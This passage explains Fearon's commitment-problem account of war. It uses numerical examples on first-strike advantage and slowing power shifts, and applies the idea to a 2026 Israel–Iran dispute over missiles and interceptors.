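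Fearon calls this a commitment problem. In his account, the declining country attacks because it fears the terms it will later have to accept in peacetime, not because it expects an invasion. Japan's leaders feared something similar as their oil ran down in 1941. A large advantage from striking first causes a related problem. If the first country wins 75% of the time when it attacks and 45% when its rival attacks, it needs at least 65% of what is in dispute to stay at peace, but its rival will leave it at most 55%. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone has caused many wars, because countries have often lived in peace for years with the same weapons.

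Advisers can still help with commitment problems. They might show that war would cost much more than either side thinks. In the eleven-period example, the first country stops preferring war once the cost to each side rises above 1.3. Powell (2006) shows that the common mechanism in commitment problems is a large and rapid shift in power, so advisers could also propose ways to slow the shift. If the first country's chance of winning fell by three percentage points a period, from 60% to 30% over the eleven periods, its rival could keep the peace by giving it slightly more than 0.9 of the prize in the first period and less in each later one. The rival would never have to promise more than it would later be willing to give.

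Netanyahu's 2026 argument about missiles and interceptors rested on a shift of this kind. Advisers in all three capitals might have agreed on the production figures, but those figures would still have been a reason for Israel to attack early. To remove that reason, Iran would have had to accept limits on its missiles that it could not quietly abandon later, and allow inspections to verify them.
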